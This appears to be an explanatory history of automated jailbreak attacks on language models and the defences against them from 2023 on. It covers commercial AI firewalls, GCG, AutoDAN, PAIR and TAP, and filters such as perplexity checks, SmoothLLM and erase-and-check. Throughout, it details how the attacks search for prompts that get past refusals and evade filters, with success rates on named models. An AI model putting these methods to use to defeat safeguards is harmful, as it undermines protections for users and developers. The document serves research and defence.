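Which firewall for language models came first depends on what counts as a firewall. Developers already filtered their models' inputs and outputs, as Wei and colleagues note, so Arthur did not invent the method. NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails before Arthur announced Shield. NeMo Guardrails also sat between users and a model, monitored traffic in both directions and could change the response, so it functioned as an AI firewall. Arthur can claim the earlier launch only if the definition excludes free software that developers must configure, or requires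 the product to be called a "firewall".

Robust Intelligence's prototype may have been earlier than either. The evidence is Warner's account, which the company's investor published after the sale to Cisco, and it does not show when the prototype first worked.

There is even less evidence about who first sold a finished product. Arthur had a beta version with selected customers in May 2023, but *Announcing Arthur Shield* (Arthur, 2023) did not say whether they paid for it. Robust Intelligence had a paying customer for its new firewall, but the date is unknown. Arthur has the earliest dated evidence of customers using a commercial product that its seller called a firewall for language models, which is a much narrower claim than the one in its headline. Fast Company Middle East's *Hallucinations, data leaks, toxic language* reported only that Arthur "claims to be the first to market".

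### Did automated jailbreaks cause the firewalls?

The two best-known automated attacks of 2023 were GCG, which uses gradients to search for jailbreaks, and TAP, which uses a language model to write and refine them in a branching search. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that GCG had been published, and Robust Intelligence published a dated blog post on TAP. The attacks and the firewalls appeared in the following order.

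| Date | Firewalls | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | | Willison describes prompt injection |
| From November 2022 | | ChatGPT's users share hand-written jailbreaks |
| January 2023 | Robust Intelligence plans its six-week prototype | |
| 31 March 2023 | | Robust Intelligence posts about a prompt injection attack on GPT-4 |
| 25 April 2023 | NVIDIA releases NeMo Guardrails | |
| 4 May 2023 | Arthur announces Shield | |
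| July 2023 | | Wei and colleagues explain and combine jailbreaks |
| 27 July 2023 | | Researchers publish GCG |
| 28 September 2023 | Armilla announces AutoGuard | |
| 5 October 2023 | Robust Intelligence offers its firewall with MongoDB | |
| 5 December 2023 | | Robust Intelligence posts about TAP |

NeMo Guardrails, Arthur Shield and Robust Intelligence's decision to build a prototype all came before GCG and TAP, so those two attacks cannot have prompted them, but hand-written attacks could have. Arthur's list of risks included attempts to bypass safety controls, and NVIDIA's documentation included an example for jailbreaking. Wenchel told Fast Company Middle East that one large technology company employed 100 people just to fix problems after users posted embarrassing responses on Twitter, and he presented Shield as a saner way to do that work.

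Attacks were only part of the case for buying a firewall. The subtitle of Arthur's press release (Arthur, 2023) listed data leaks, false statements and toxic language, while malicious prompts were mentioned further down. A model can produce false or offensive text without anyone attacking it. Wenchel said that data leaks were "keeping people up at night". In the week of the launch, Samsung banned ChatGPT from its offices after employees had uploaded proprietary source code, a leak that involved no attack on a model.

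Robust Intelligence's immediate reason for building a firewall was the loss of sales. Singer also worried that language models would expose medical records and tax information. According to Fast Company Middle East, Arthur began work on Shield as soon as ChatGPT appeared, because customers were rushing to use language models and wanted help limiting the damage. The popularity of ChatGPT therefore explains the timing of these products better than any particular attack does.

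Launch documents are imperfect evidence of motive, since a company lists the risks it expects customers to pay to avoid and could leave out an attack that had worried its engineers. But GCG and TAP could not have motivated the products launched by May 2023, because both attacks were published later.

AutoGuard's timing makes it a more plausible response to GCG. Armilla announced it two months after GCG and advertised it as protection against jailbreaks, among other things, but did not mention automated attacks. The company cited its own testing, feedback from customers and experts, and the need to comply with initiatives such as Canada's new voluntary code for generative AI.

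## 2023: gradient search for jailbreaks and the first text filters against it

Until the summer of 2023, people usually had to devise new jailbreaks themselves. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), published on 27 July, automated that work with a search. It appends a string of apparently random text to a forbidden request and keeps changing the string until the model agrees to answer. Within about ten weeks, other researchers had proposed four ways to detect or disrupt such strings. In October, another gradient attack, AutoDAN, produced text so readable that perplexity filters, the simplest of the four defences, could not distinguish it from ordinary messages.

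### Choosing which word to swap

The gradient attacks on image classifiers changed every pixel slightly, but an attacker working with text has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible strings of 20 tokens.

An attacker can instead start from any string and improve it one token at a time. But a 20-token string has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and finding the best one by trial would mean running the model on every swap at each step.

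*HotFlip* (2017), an attack on a classifier that reads text character by character, avoids most of these runs by using gradients. It represents each symbol as a list of zeros containing a single one, whose place in the list identifies the symbol. Replacing symbol a with symbol b at position i turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The change in the classifier's error L is therefore approximately

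∂L/∂x_{i,b} − ∂L/∂x_{i,a},

and one gradient calculation supplies these derivatives for every symbol at every position. *OutFlip* (2021) restates the method for whole words and allows a swap only between similar words of the same part of speech, which keeps the change inconspicuous. A jailbreaker does not need that restriction, because no person has to overlook the change.

In 2019 Wallace and colleagues built on HotFlip to find universal adversarial triggers, short phrases that cause errors when attached to many different inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, a 2020 survey, reports that the triggers made sentiment classifiers err in a chosen direction and reading-comprehension models give an answer the attacker chose. Triggers found on one model could also work on others.

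AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then runs the model on each of them and compares the measured errors. This check is needed because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. For example, if the error is 2.0, the gradient might predict that token A would lower it to 1.6 and token B to 1.8, when A actually raises it to 2.3 and B lowers it to 1.7.

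These methods still did not reliably jailbreak chat models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, cites other researchers who had tried automatic search earlier that year and failed.

### How GCG works

The search needs a number to minimise. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, since a request has many possible answers and the attacker wants a suffix that works on many requests. GCG aims only for the opening of the reply, a phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y* is the target opening, the loss is

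L(x) = −log p(y* | x).

The loss is about 4.6 when the model gives the opening a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 at 50%. The loss doesn't measure the rest of the reply, so the attack relies on the model continuing as it began. Qi and colleagues later found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, which helps explain why the model often does continue. The opening has to repeat the request because a suffix could otherwise achieve a low loss by changing the subject, for example by getting the model to agree to tell a joke.

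In the published experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens. At each step, GCG used the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for each token, which gave 5,120 possible swaps. It picked 512 of them at random, ran the model on each resulting prompt, and kept the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps it had tested 256,000 prompts, a negligible fraction of the roughly 10^90 possible suffixes. An attacker needs only a suffix that works, though, even if there is no guarantee that it is the best one.

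GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in where it runs its tests at each step. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and runs all its tests there, whereas GCG spreads them over the whole suffix, using the same number of model runs.

To make a universal suffix, the researchers summed the losses for 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. To help the suffix work on other models, they also summed the losses from several open models.

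### Results on open and closed models

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, to test GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. The attack succeeds on a string if the model reproduces it exactly, and on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out. The two main targets were Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with ChatGPT outputs in its training data, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

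On 100 of the strings, GCG succeeded 88% of the time with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, while AutoPrompt managed 25% and 3%. When universal suffixes were tested on 100 instructions that the search had not used, both methods reached 98% with Vicuna. With Llama 2, which was harder to attack, GCG reached 84% and AutoPrompt 35%.

When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each instruction on Llama 2, it succeeded on only 56% of them. Oddly, the universal suffix had a higher success rate, even on instructions that weren't used to find it. Perhaps this is because a suffix that must work on 25 requests can't depend on the quirks of any one of them.

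The researchers then tried suffixes from open models on closed ones, using 388 harmful instructions.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best 20-token suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked. The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. For PaLM 2, the researchers also generated eight responses to each prompt and counted the best, so its 66.0% reflects up to 32 responses per request. The paper's text reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than the figures in its table.

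Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. Longer searches did not always help. In one run, the success rate on closed models rose for about the first half of the search, then began to fall as the suffix became too specialised to the open models, where the loss was still going down.

Some of the work was still manual. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication.

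Many later studies counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked this method against 600 responses they had labelled by hand. The method overstated the attack success rate by 10% on Vicuna-7B, 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4.

### Perplexity filters

The academic defences of August to October 2023, unlike the firewalls from NVIDIA and Arthur, were direct responses to GCG, and their designers tested them on GCG suffixes.

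Most of these defences worked on the text outside the model. Adversarial training, a defence used in image classification, looked too slow because a single GCG attack could take hours to compute. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried a faster version that mixed human-written harmful prompts into a model's training. Attacks on the resulting model still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

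GCG's suffixes had an obvious flaw, which was that they looked like gibberish. A language model can measure this with perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) ].

Suppose a four-token question has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. If each token in a four-token suffix has a probability of 0.001, the suffix has a perplexity of 1,000. A filter with a threshold of 400 would pass the question and block the suffix. But the eight tokens together have a perplexity of about 56, so the filter would pass the combined prompt. A windowed filter avoids this by measuring short stretches of the text separately.

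In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG for 50 hours and measured the perplexity of the resulting prompts with GPT-2, a small open model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. They also measured about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Short phrases, computer code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English tended to raise the score.

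A threshold on perplexity alone would therefore block many harmless users. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier that also used prompt length, because GCG's prompts were long while many of the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were very short. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and the reported scores imply only one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. The researchers ran GCG only with its default settings, so the test gave little evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who chose a shorter suffix or tried to lower its perplexity.

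Jain and colleagues tested such attackers. Their windowed filter caught every ordinary GCG prompt on five open models. They then rewrote the attack's loss as

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl,

where L_ppl penalises high perplexity and α sets how much the attacker cares about it. With α at 0.1, the prompts almost always passed a filter on the whole text, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With larger values of α, the attack stopped working as a jailbreak. Shortening the suffix to 10 tokens helped the attacker, raising the share that passed the windowed filter to 32%.

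The researchers found this surprising, because attacks on image classifiers usually defeat such defences easily. They attributed the result to the weakness of existing methods for searching over text and warned that it might not last.

The filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions when it measured the whole text and 8.9% when it measured the text in windows. Jain and colleagues called it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead of blocking them.

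### Paraphrasing

Another way to deal with a strange suffix is to rewrite the prompt without it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. The paraphrase usually kept the harmful request and dropped the gibberish, so the defense still relied on the target model to refuse.

Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. On Guanaco-7B, another open model, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% of harmful requests that the model answered without an attack. Paraphrasing can restore refusals only in a model that has learned to refuse, so it did little for Alpaca-7B, which answered 95% of harmful requests without any attack. GCG's success rate on that model fell from 96% to 88%.

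Paraphrasing reduced the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes answered the user's question instead of rewording it, and the target model then thanked the user for the information. Each message also required an extra call to a language model.

Paraphrasing is not guaranteed to stop an attack, and Jain and colleagues showed how an attacker could defeat it. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, they searched for an input that made it reproduce a 10-token attack string exactly. The search required the paraphraser's weights. They expected the attack to be harder without them, but did not measure how much harder.

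### SmoothLLM

GCG's suffixes also usually stop working if a few of their characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) based a defence on this. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and gets a response to every copy. It then classifies each response as a jailbreak or not, and gives the user one of the responses from the majority group.

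Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% of the time on Llama 2. Using two copies with 10% of the characters replaced cut those rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. When the defence replaced random characters and used more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%.

The vote increases whatever tendency the individual copies have. If each copy has an 80% chance of disabling the attack, the defence with ten copies succeeds about 99.4% of the time. If the attack tolerates typing errors, so that each copy has only a 30% chance of disabling it, the defence succeeds only about 15% of the time, half as often as it would with a single altered copy. The general formula, for N copies that each disable the attack with probability a, is

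Σ C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N.

Robey and colleagues offer this formula as a guarantee, but it requires a value for a. They calculate a from the lengths of the prompt and suffix and the number of characters changed, by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works whenever fewer do. Real suffixes may not have such a sharp limit, and a defender who has never seen a suffix does not know its k. The guarantee also covers only attacks that append a suffix. Against PAIR, which uses a language model to write readable jailbreaks, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate with Vicuna and GPT-4, although it did much better with GPT-3.5.

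The damaged copies made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters and using 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Changing more characters lowered accuracy further. The vote also depends on a check that recognises jailbroken responses, and a reliable enough check could block the answer by itself.

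Robey and colleagues argue that attackers do most of the computing, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix and SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 to answer one prompt. This comparison understates the defence's computing load, because an attacker can reuse a universal suffix while the defence has to process every message, including harmless ones. A service that ran ten copies of each message instead of one would make 256,000 extra queries after about 28,000 messages.

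The researchers also tested an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so they optimised suffixes against a simplified version that has one, then tried them on the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG. This is useful evidence about attacks that use that simplified version, but a different search might have succeeded.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold even for attacks not yet invented. Their method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d. A safety filter inspects the original and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

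Suppose someone appends 15 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20. After 15 removals, the filter checks the original request alone. If it flags that request, the system flags the attack, whatever the 15 tokens are. The share of plain harmful requests that the filter flags is therefore the minimum share of attacked requests that the system will catch. On AdvBench, this was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task.

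The guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the harmful request intact and adds no more than d tokens in a position that the method checks. It does not cover rewording the request, encoding it in Base64 or splitting it over several messages. With d at 20, it also does not cover the longer suffix that Zou and colleagues made by joining three 20-token suffixes. Even without an attack, the filter may find it harder to recognise harmful requests unlike those in AdvBench.

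The number of checks grows quickly as the defense covers more positions. A suffix requires d + 1 checks, or 21 when d is 20. If the added block can be anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows with n × d, to about 2,000 for a 100-token prompt with the same d. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, erasing up to three from a 100-token prompt produces 166,750 shortened versions. Kumar and colleagues also propose faster variants that lack the guarantee. One of them, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, detected more than 90% of GCG attacks.

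Each check adds a chance of a false alarm. Cutting the end off "How do I kill a Python process?" can leave "How do I kill a", which a filter might well flag. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce such mistakes. When erasing up to 20 tokens, the system passed 98% of harmless prompts using DistilBERT and 97% using Llama 2.

### AutoDAN and readable attacks

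The weakness in text search that Jain and colleagues had described lasted less than two months. Zhu and colleagues designed AutoDAN to search for a suffix that was both effective and readable. (Another team, Liu and colleagues, gave the same name to a different attack, and Kumar and colleagues note that both get past perplexity filters.)

GCG with a perplexity penalty had struggled because it revised a string of fixed length. Changing an early word in a sentence can make everything after it ungrammatical. AutoDAN writes from left to right, as a language model does, and finishes choosing each token before it goes on to the next. It scores a candidate token v, given the prompt so far, as

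w · log p(y* | prompt so far, v) + log p(v | prompt so far).

The first term is high if v makes the target opening more likely. The second is high if v is a natural next word, and w sets the balance between them. AutoDAN uses both terms to shortlist candidates as well as to test them, because a shortlist based only on the gradient often contains no readable words.

Adding the terms also means that the attack mainly steers the text where English allows a choice. Many words sound natural after "a cup of", so the first term can determine which one is chosen. After "the United States of", almost any word but "America" would receive a large penalty.

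Zhu and colleagues set their filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. On Vicuna-7B, the filter reduced GCG's success rate on new requests from 96.4% to zero. GCG with a perplexity penalty still succeeded 21.1% of the time, and AutoDAN succeeded 88.0% of the time with or without the filter.

No other threshold would have solved the problem. Perplexity filters had worked against GCG because its text was harder to predict than what people write, but AutoDAN's text was easier to predict. Its suffixes had a median perplexity of about 12, compared with 126 for users' prompts. To push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

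AutoDAN's suffixes also resembled human jailbreaks, although the search had no examples to copy. Some moved the request into a fictional setting or another language, and others gave detailed instructions about the format of the answer. Zhu and colleagues link these strategies to the two causes Wei and colleagues had proposed, mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

AutoDAN's readable suffixes transferred better than GCG's when the attacker used only one open model. Zhu and colleagues tried suffixes made with Vicuna-7B on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which filtered inputs and outputs as an AI firewall does. AutoDAN obtained forbidden answers 58.9% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 28.9% from GPT-4, against 12.8% and 0% for GCG. Azure's input filter let through 79.4% of AutoDAN's prompts, and its output filter then reduced the success rate on GPT-3.5 only from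 66.1% to 58.9%. Most of the protection in this test came from the models' own refusals.

AutoDAN was a less direct threat to the other defences. Erase-and-check still guarantees detection of a readable suffix if it is short enough, but AutoDAN typically needed up to 50 tokens to reach its highest success rate. A paraphraser would drop gibberish but may preserve a readable fictional setting. Results on PAIR suggest that readable text may also survive the typing errors SmoothLLM introduces.

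### What later tests found

Perplexity filters changed how people designed attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for new jailbreaks. It criticizes the usual measure because scores from different language models are not comparable, so the same attack may be scored as fluent by one filter and unusual by another.

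*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that BEAST, a later automated attack, left very little for a perplexity filter to detect. Across 21 examples, the attack raised the average perplexity in nine and the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in only two. Perplexity also varied so much between ordinary examples that any threshold would have produced many errors. It concluded that such filters could support other defences but were not practical alone.

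*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for prompt injection against Google's Gemini models. A perplexity filter worked extremely well on an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly on one that produced readable text. The filter may need almost no extra computation, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* refines the idea by looking for individual suspicious tokens, but it can still only detect attacks that contain them.

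Researchers also tried to reduce SmoothLLM's damage to ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random typing errors with rewrites that preserve the meaning, and learns which rewrite to use for each prompt. In tests on three models against three attacks, it reported a better balance between security and normal performance than earlier defences. The method's designers ran those tests themselves, and a 2025 retest of twelve defences showed how much such results can depend on the attacks chosen.

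In 2026 Mia and colleagues tested various defences that operate while a model runs, using nine attacks and two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. How much a defence helped depended heavily on the model and the attack, and defences could also cause many refusals of harmless requests, worse answers and long delays. The researchers argue that evaluators should report how much a defence adds to the refusals a model already makes.

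## Late 2023 to 2024: language models that write jailbreaks, and guard models

GCG and AutoDAN use gradients, so an attacker needs the weights of at least one model to run them. In October 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which needs no weights. A second language model writes a jailbreak in ordinary English and revises it based on the target's reply. In December, Robust Intelligence and Yale University extended PAIR into a branching search called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). Meta released Llama Guard the same month, a guard model that developers could download and run alongside their own models.

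### One model questions another

Researchers had used one language model to test another before ChatGPT came out. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive, given the question.

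The questioning model wrote 500,000 questions from only a one-line instruction. The classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. To raise that share, the researchers showed the model some of its earlier questions as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r was the classifier's score for the reply and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1.

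Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for drawing offensive replies, raised the share of such replies above 40%. But by then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model kept repeating one theme that worked. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept the questions more varied, but they drew fewer offensive replies. Repetition is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to find many different faults than for an attacker, who needs only one question that works.

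These questions were not jailbreaks, because the chatbot's polite behavior came from a written prompt rather than from training to refuse, and most of the questions were harmless in themselves. Perez and colleagues also warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure, and they recommended using the method alongside manual testing.

### PAIR

In Perez's experiments, the questioning model learned from scores and did not read the chatbot's replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method in which the attacker model does read the target's replies. The researchers, four of whom also designed the SmoothLLM defence, give the attacker a forbidden request and instructions to get it answered. It writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is a jailbreak. If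 it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the score, writes a short comment on what to change, and produces a new prompt.

The attacker receives the whole history of its attempts, but the target receives only the latest prompt, so earlier refusals can't make it more likely to refuse. The attacker's instructions come in three versions, which recommend role play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. The role-play version produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B.

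PAIR can run many conversations at once. Chao and colleagues found that most successes came in the first or second round, and that an attacker run for more than 50 rounds tended to get stuck repeating itself. They settled on 30 conversations of up to three rounds, or at most 90 queries per request. Since the attacker has no feedback in the first round, much of PAIR's success must come from starting many separate conversations.

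In tests on 100 harmful requests, reported in the paper's July 2024 revision, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3% against Claude Instant and none against Claude 2. Another table gives 93% for what appears to be the same test on Vicuna, so differences of a few points between attacks may mean little.

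The "twenty queries" in the title is an average over successful attacks only. On GPT-4, successful attacks took an average of 23.7 queries. If every failed request used all 90 queries, the average over all requests would be about 58.

PAIR was still far more efficient than GCG. It jailbroke Vicuna in about half a minute for about three cents, while GCG needed nearly two hours on a data-centre graphics processor. The size of the gap depends on how one counts GCG's queries. Dark Reading's *Researchers Use AI to Jailbreak ChatGPT, Other LLMs* (2023) reported the researchers' claim of a 10,000-fold improvement, while the revised paper claims more than 250-fold. These figures fit the paper's two query counts for GCG, 256,000 in one table and 5,120 in another.

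PAIR's prompts are readable, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. The filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-4, PAIR's success rate fell from 48% to 40%. GPT-3.5 was an exception, where it fell from 51% to 17%. These tests were static, using prompts that PAIR had found on undefended models.

### TAP step by step

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues identified two inefficiencies in PAIR. Its parallel conversations all start from the same few sets of instructions, so many opening prompts use nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker's prompts also drift off topic. If the request is for a way to cut down a stop sign, a prompt about repairing a fallen one is useless to the attacker even if the target answers it in full.

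TAP uses an attacker model and an evaluator model, and repeats four steps:

1. **Branch.** The attacker writes four new versions of each prompt that survived the previous round.
2. **Remove off-topic prompts.** The evaluator compares each new prompt with the original request and discards any that ask for something else. The target never sees these.
3. **Query and score.** The target responds to the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
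4. **Keep the best.** If no response scores 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, with their histories, and branches again.

The search runs for at most ten rounds. The first produces 4 prompts and the second 16, of which TAP keeps 10. Each of the eight later rounds can then produce 40, so the most queries TAP can send to the target is

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

The paper gives a looser limit of 400 (10 × 4 × 10). PAIR is the special case with one branch and no pruning.

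These figures count only queries to the target. Every prompt also requires a call to the attacker, and the evaluator checks the prompt's topic and scores the target's response. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the whole process cost less than $3 per request on the closed models.

### Results on 50 requests

Mehrotra and colleagues tested both attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. GPT-4 also decided which attacks had succeeded. The researchers then labelled the responses themselves, without knowing which attack had produced each one. The attack success rates were as follows.

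| Target model | PAIR, judged by GPT-4 | TAP, judged by GPT-4 | PAIR, judged by people | TAP, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 98% | 82% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 84% | 58% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 62% | 88% |
| PaLM 2 | 86% | 98% | 62% | 70% |
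| Gemini Pro | 81% | 96% | 62% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% | 22% | 42% |

On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries. PAIR succeeded on 60%, with an average of 37.7 queries according to the paper's text and 39.6 according to its table. The table lists 37.7 for GPT-3.5, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong column. With 50 requests, chance typically shifts the difference between two such rates by about 8 percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap.

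TAP's lead on GPT-4 shrinks to 14 points when measured by the human labels, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9. But TAP was ahead on all nine models, averaging 66% to PAIR's 53%, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

The researchers put GPT-4's false-positive rate as a judge at 13% and found no jailbreaks that it had missed. False positives matter more here than in an ordinary test because TAP stops at the first response that scores 10, so a mistaken 10 ends the search and counts as a success. The claim of no misses is hard to reconcile with the table, where people counted more successes than GPT-4 did for PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo.

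PAIR also seems to have been allowed fewer queries. It averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2, where it never succeeded, so 60 was presumably its limit. TAP could send up to 340, and it averaged 116 on Claude 3 Opus, compared with 55 for PAIR. Some of TAP's lead on difficult models may therefore come from sending more queries. This can't explain the results on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, where TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries.

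To check that they had not tuned TAP to the 50 requests, Mehrotra and colleagues generated 123 new ones after they had finished designing it. With GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 89% of these, and PAIR again succeeded on 60%. However, the new requests were variations on AdvBench's, so the test covered only similar material.

The clear failure was against Llama 2, which TAP jailbroke on only 2 of the 50 requests. GCG succeeded 54% of the time, using about 256,000 queries and the model's weights. That figure comes from the PAIR paper, which also reports a GCG success rate of only 2% on its set of 100 requests. It is therefore uncertain how vulnerable Llama 2 was to GCG, but its resistance to PAIR and TAP did not guarantee resistance to a gradient search.

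### Which parts of TAP matter

The researchers removed parts of TAP and tested each version on GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times for each request to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Without the off-topic check, the success rate fell to 72%, a drop that could be due to chance, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Branching therefore produced most of the extra successes, and the off-topic check accounted for most of the reduction in queries.

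The check also helps because one off-topic prompt tends to lead to another. Up to half of the prompts that followed an off-topic one were also off topic, a much higher share than after a prompt that kept to the request. If off-topic prompts stay in the search, they can also fill all ten places that TAP carries into the next round.

Ranking the prompts seems to have mattered less. In one test, the evaluator gave only a pass or a fail. All the prompts left after a round had failed, so TAP couldn't rank them and had to choose arbitrarily which ten to keep. It still did as well as when it kept the best prompts, reaching 86% with about the same number of queries.

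When the weaker GPT-3.5 was the evaluator, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell to 4%, because GPT-3.5 often labeled attempts successful too early, which stopped the search. With Llama Guard as the evaluator and no off-topic check, the success rate was 26%, with an average of 78.7 queries.

### Using the same prompt on another model

Jailbreaks found by TAP often worked on other models. Of the 42 that worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 31 on Gemini Pro and 24 on GPT-4, but only 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. PAIR found only 22 on GPT-4 Turbo, but 18 of them also worked on GPT-4, a larger share than TAP's. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that this is because PAIR succeeds mainly on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model.

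GCG suffixes made with Vicuna did much worse, working on 4 of 50 requests with GPT-3.5 and none with GPT-4. Zou and colleagues, who had optimised their best suffix on more than one request, had reported far higher rates. The TAP researchers suspected that OpenAI had since updated its models.

The scoring in this test favoured the attack, because GPT-4 judged each response ten times and a single positive verdict counted as success. If a judge wrongly accepts a borderline response 13% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept that response at least once in ten tries about 75% of the time. The attack scored zero on Llama 2, which suggests that GPT-4 did not mistake plain refusals for successful jailbreaks, so any inflation probably came from vague or partial answers.

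### Are more capable models easier to break?

Robust Intelligence announced TAP in *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023). Its findings include "More capable LLMs are easier to break", and the announcement ends by inviting readers to ask about the company's AI Firewall.

The results support this only weakly. GPT-4 judged TAP successful on 76% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 90% against GPT-4, but human labelers reversed the order, with 80% and 74%. On the 123 new requests, the rates for the two models were nearly equal, at 90% and 89%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the announcement, was easier to jailbreak than its predecessors by both measures.

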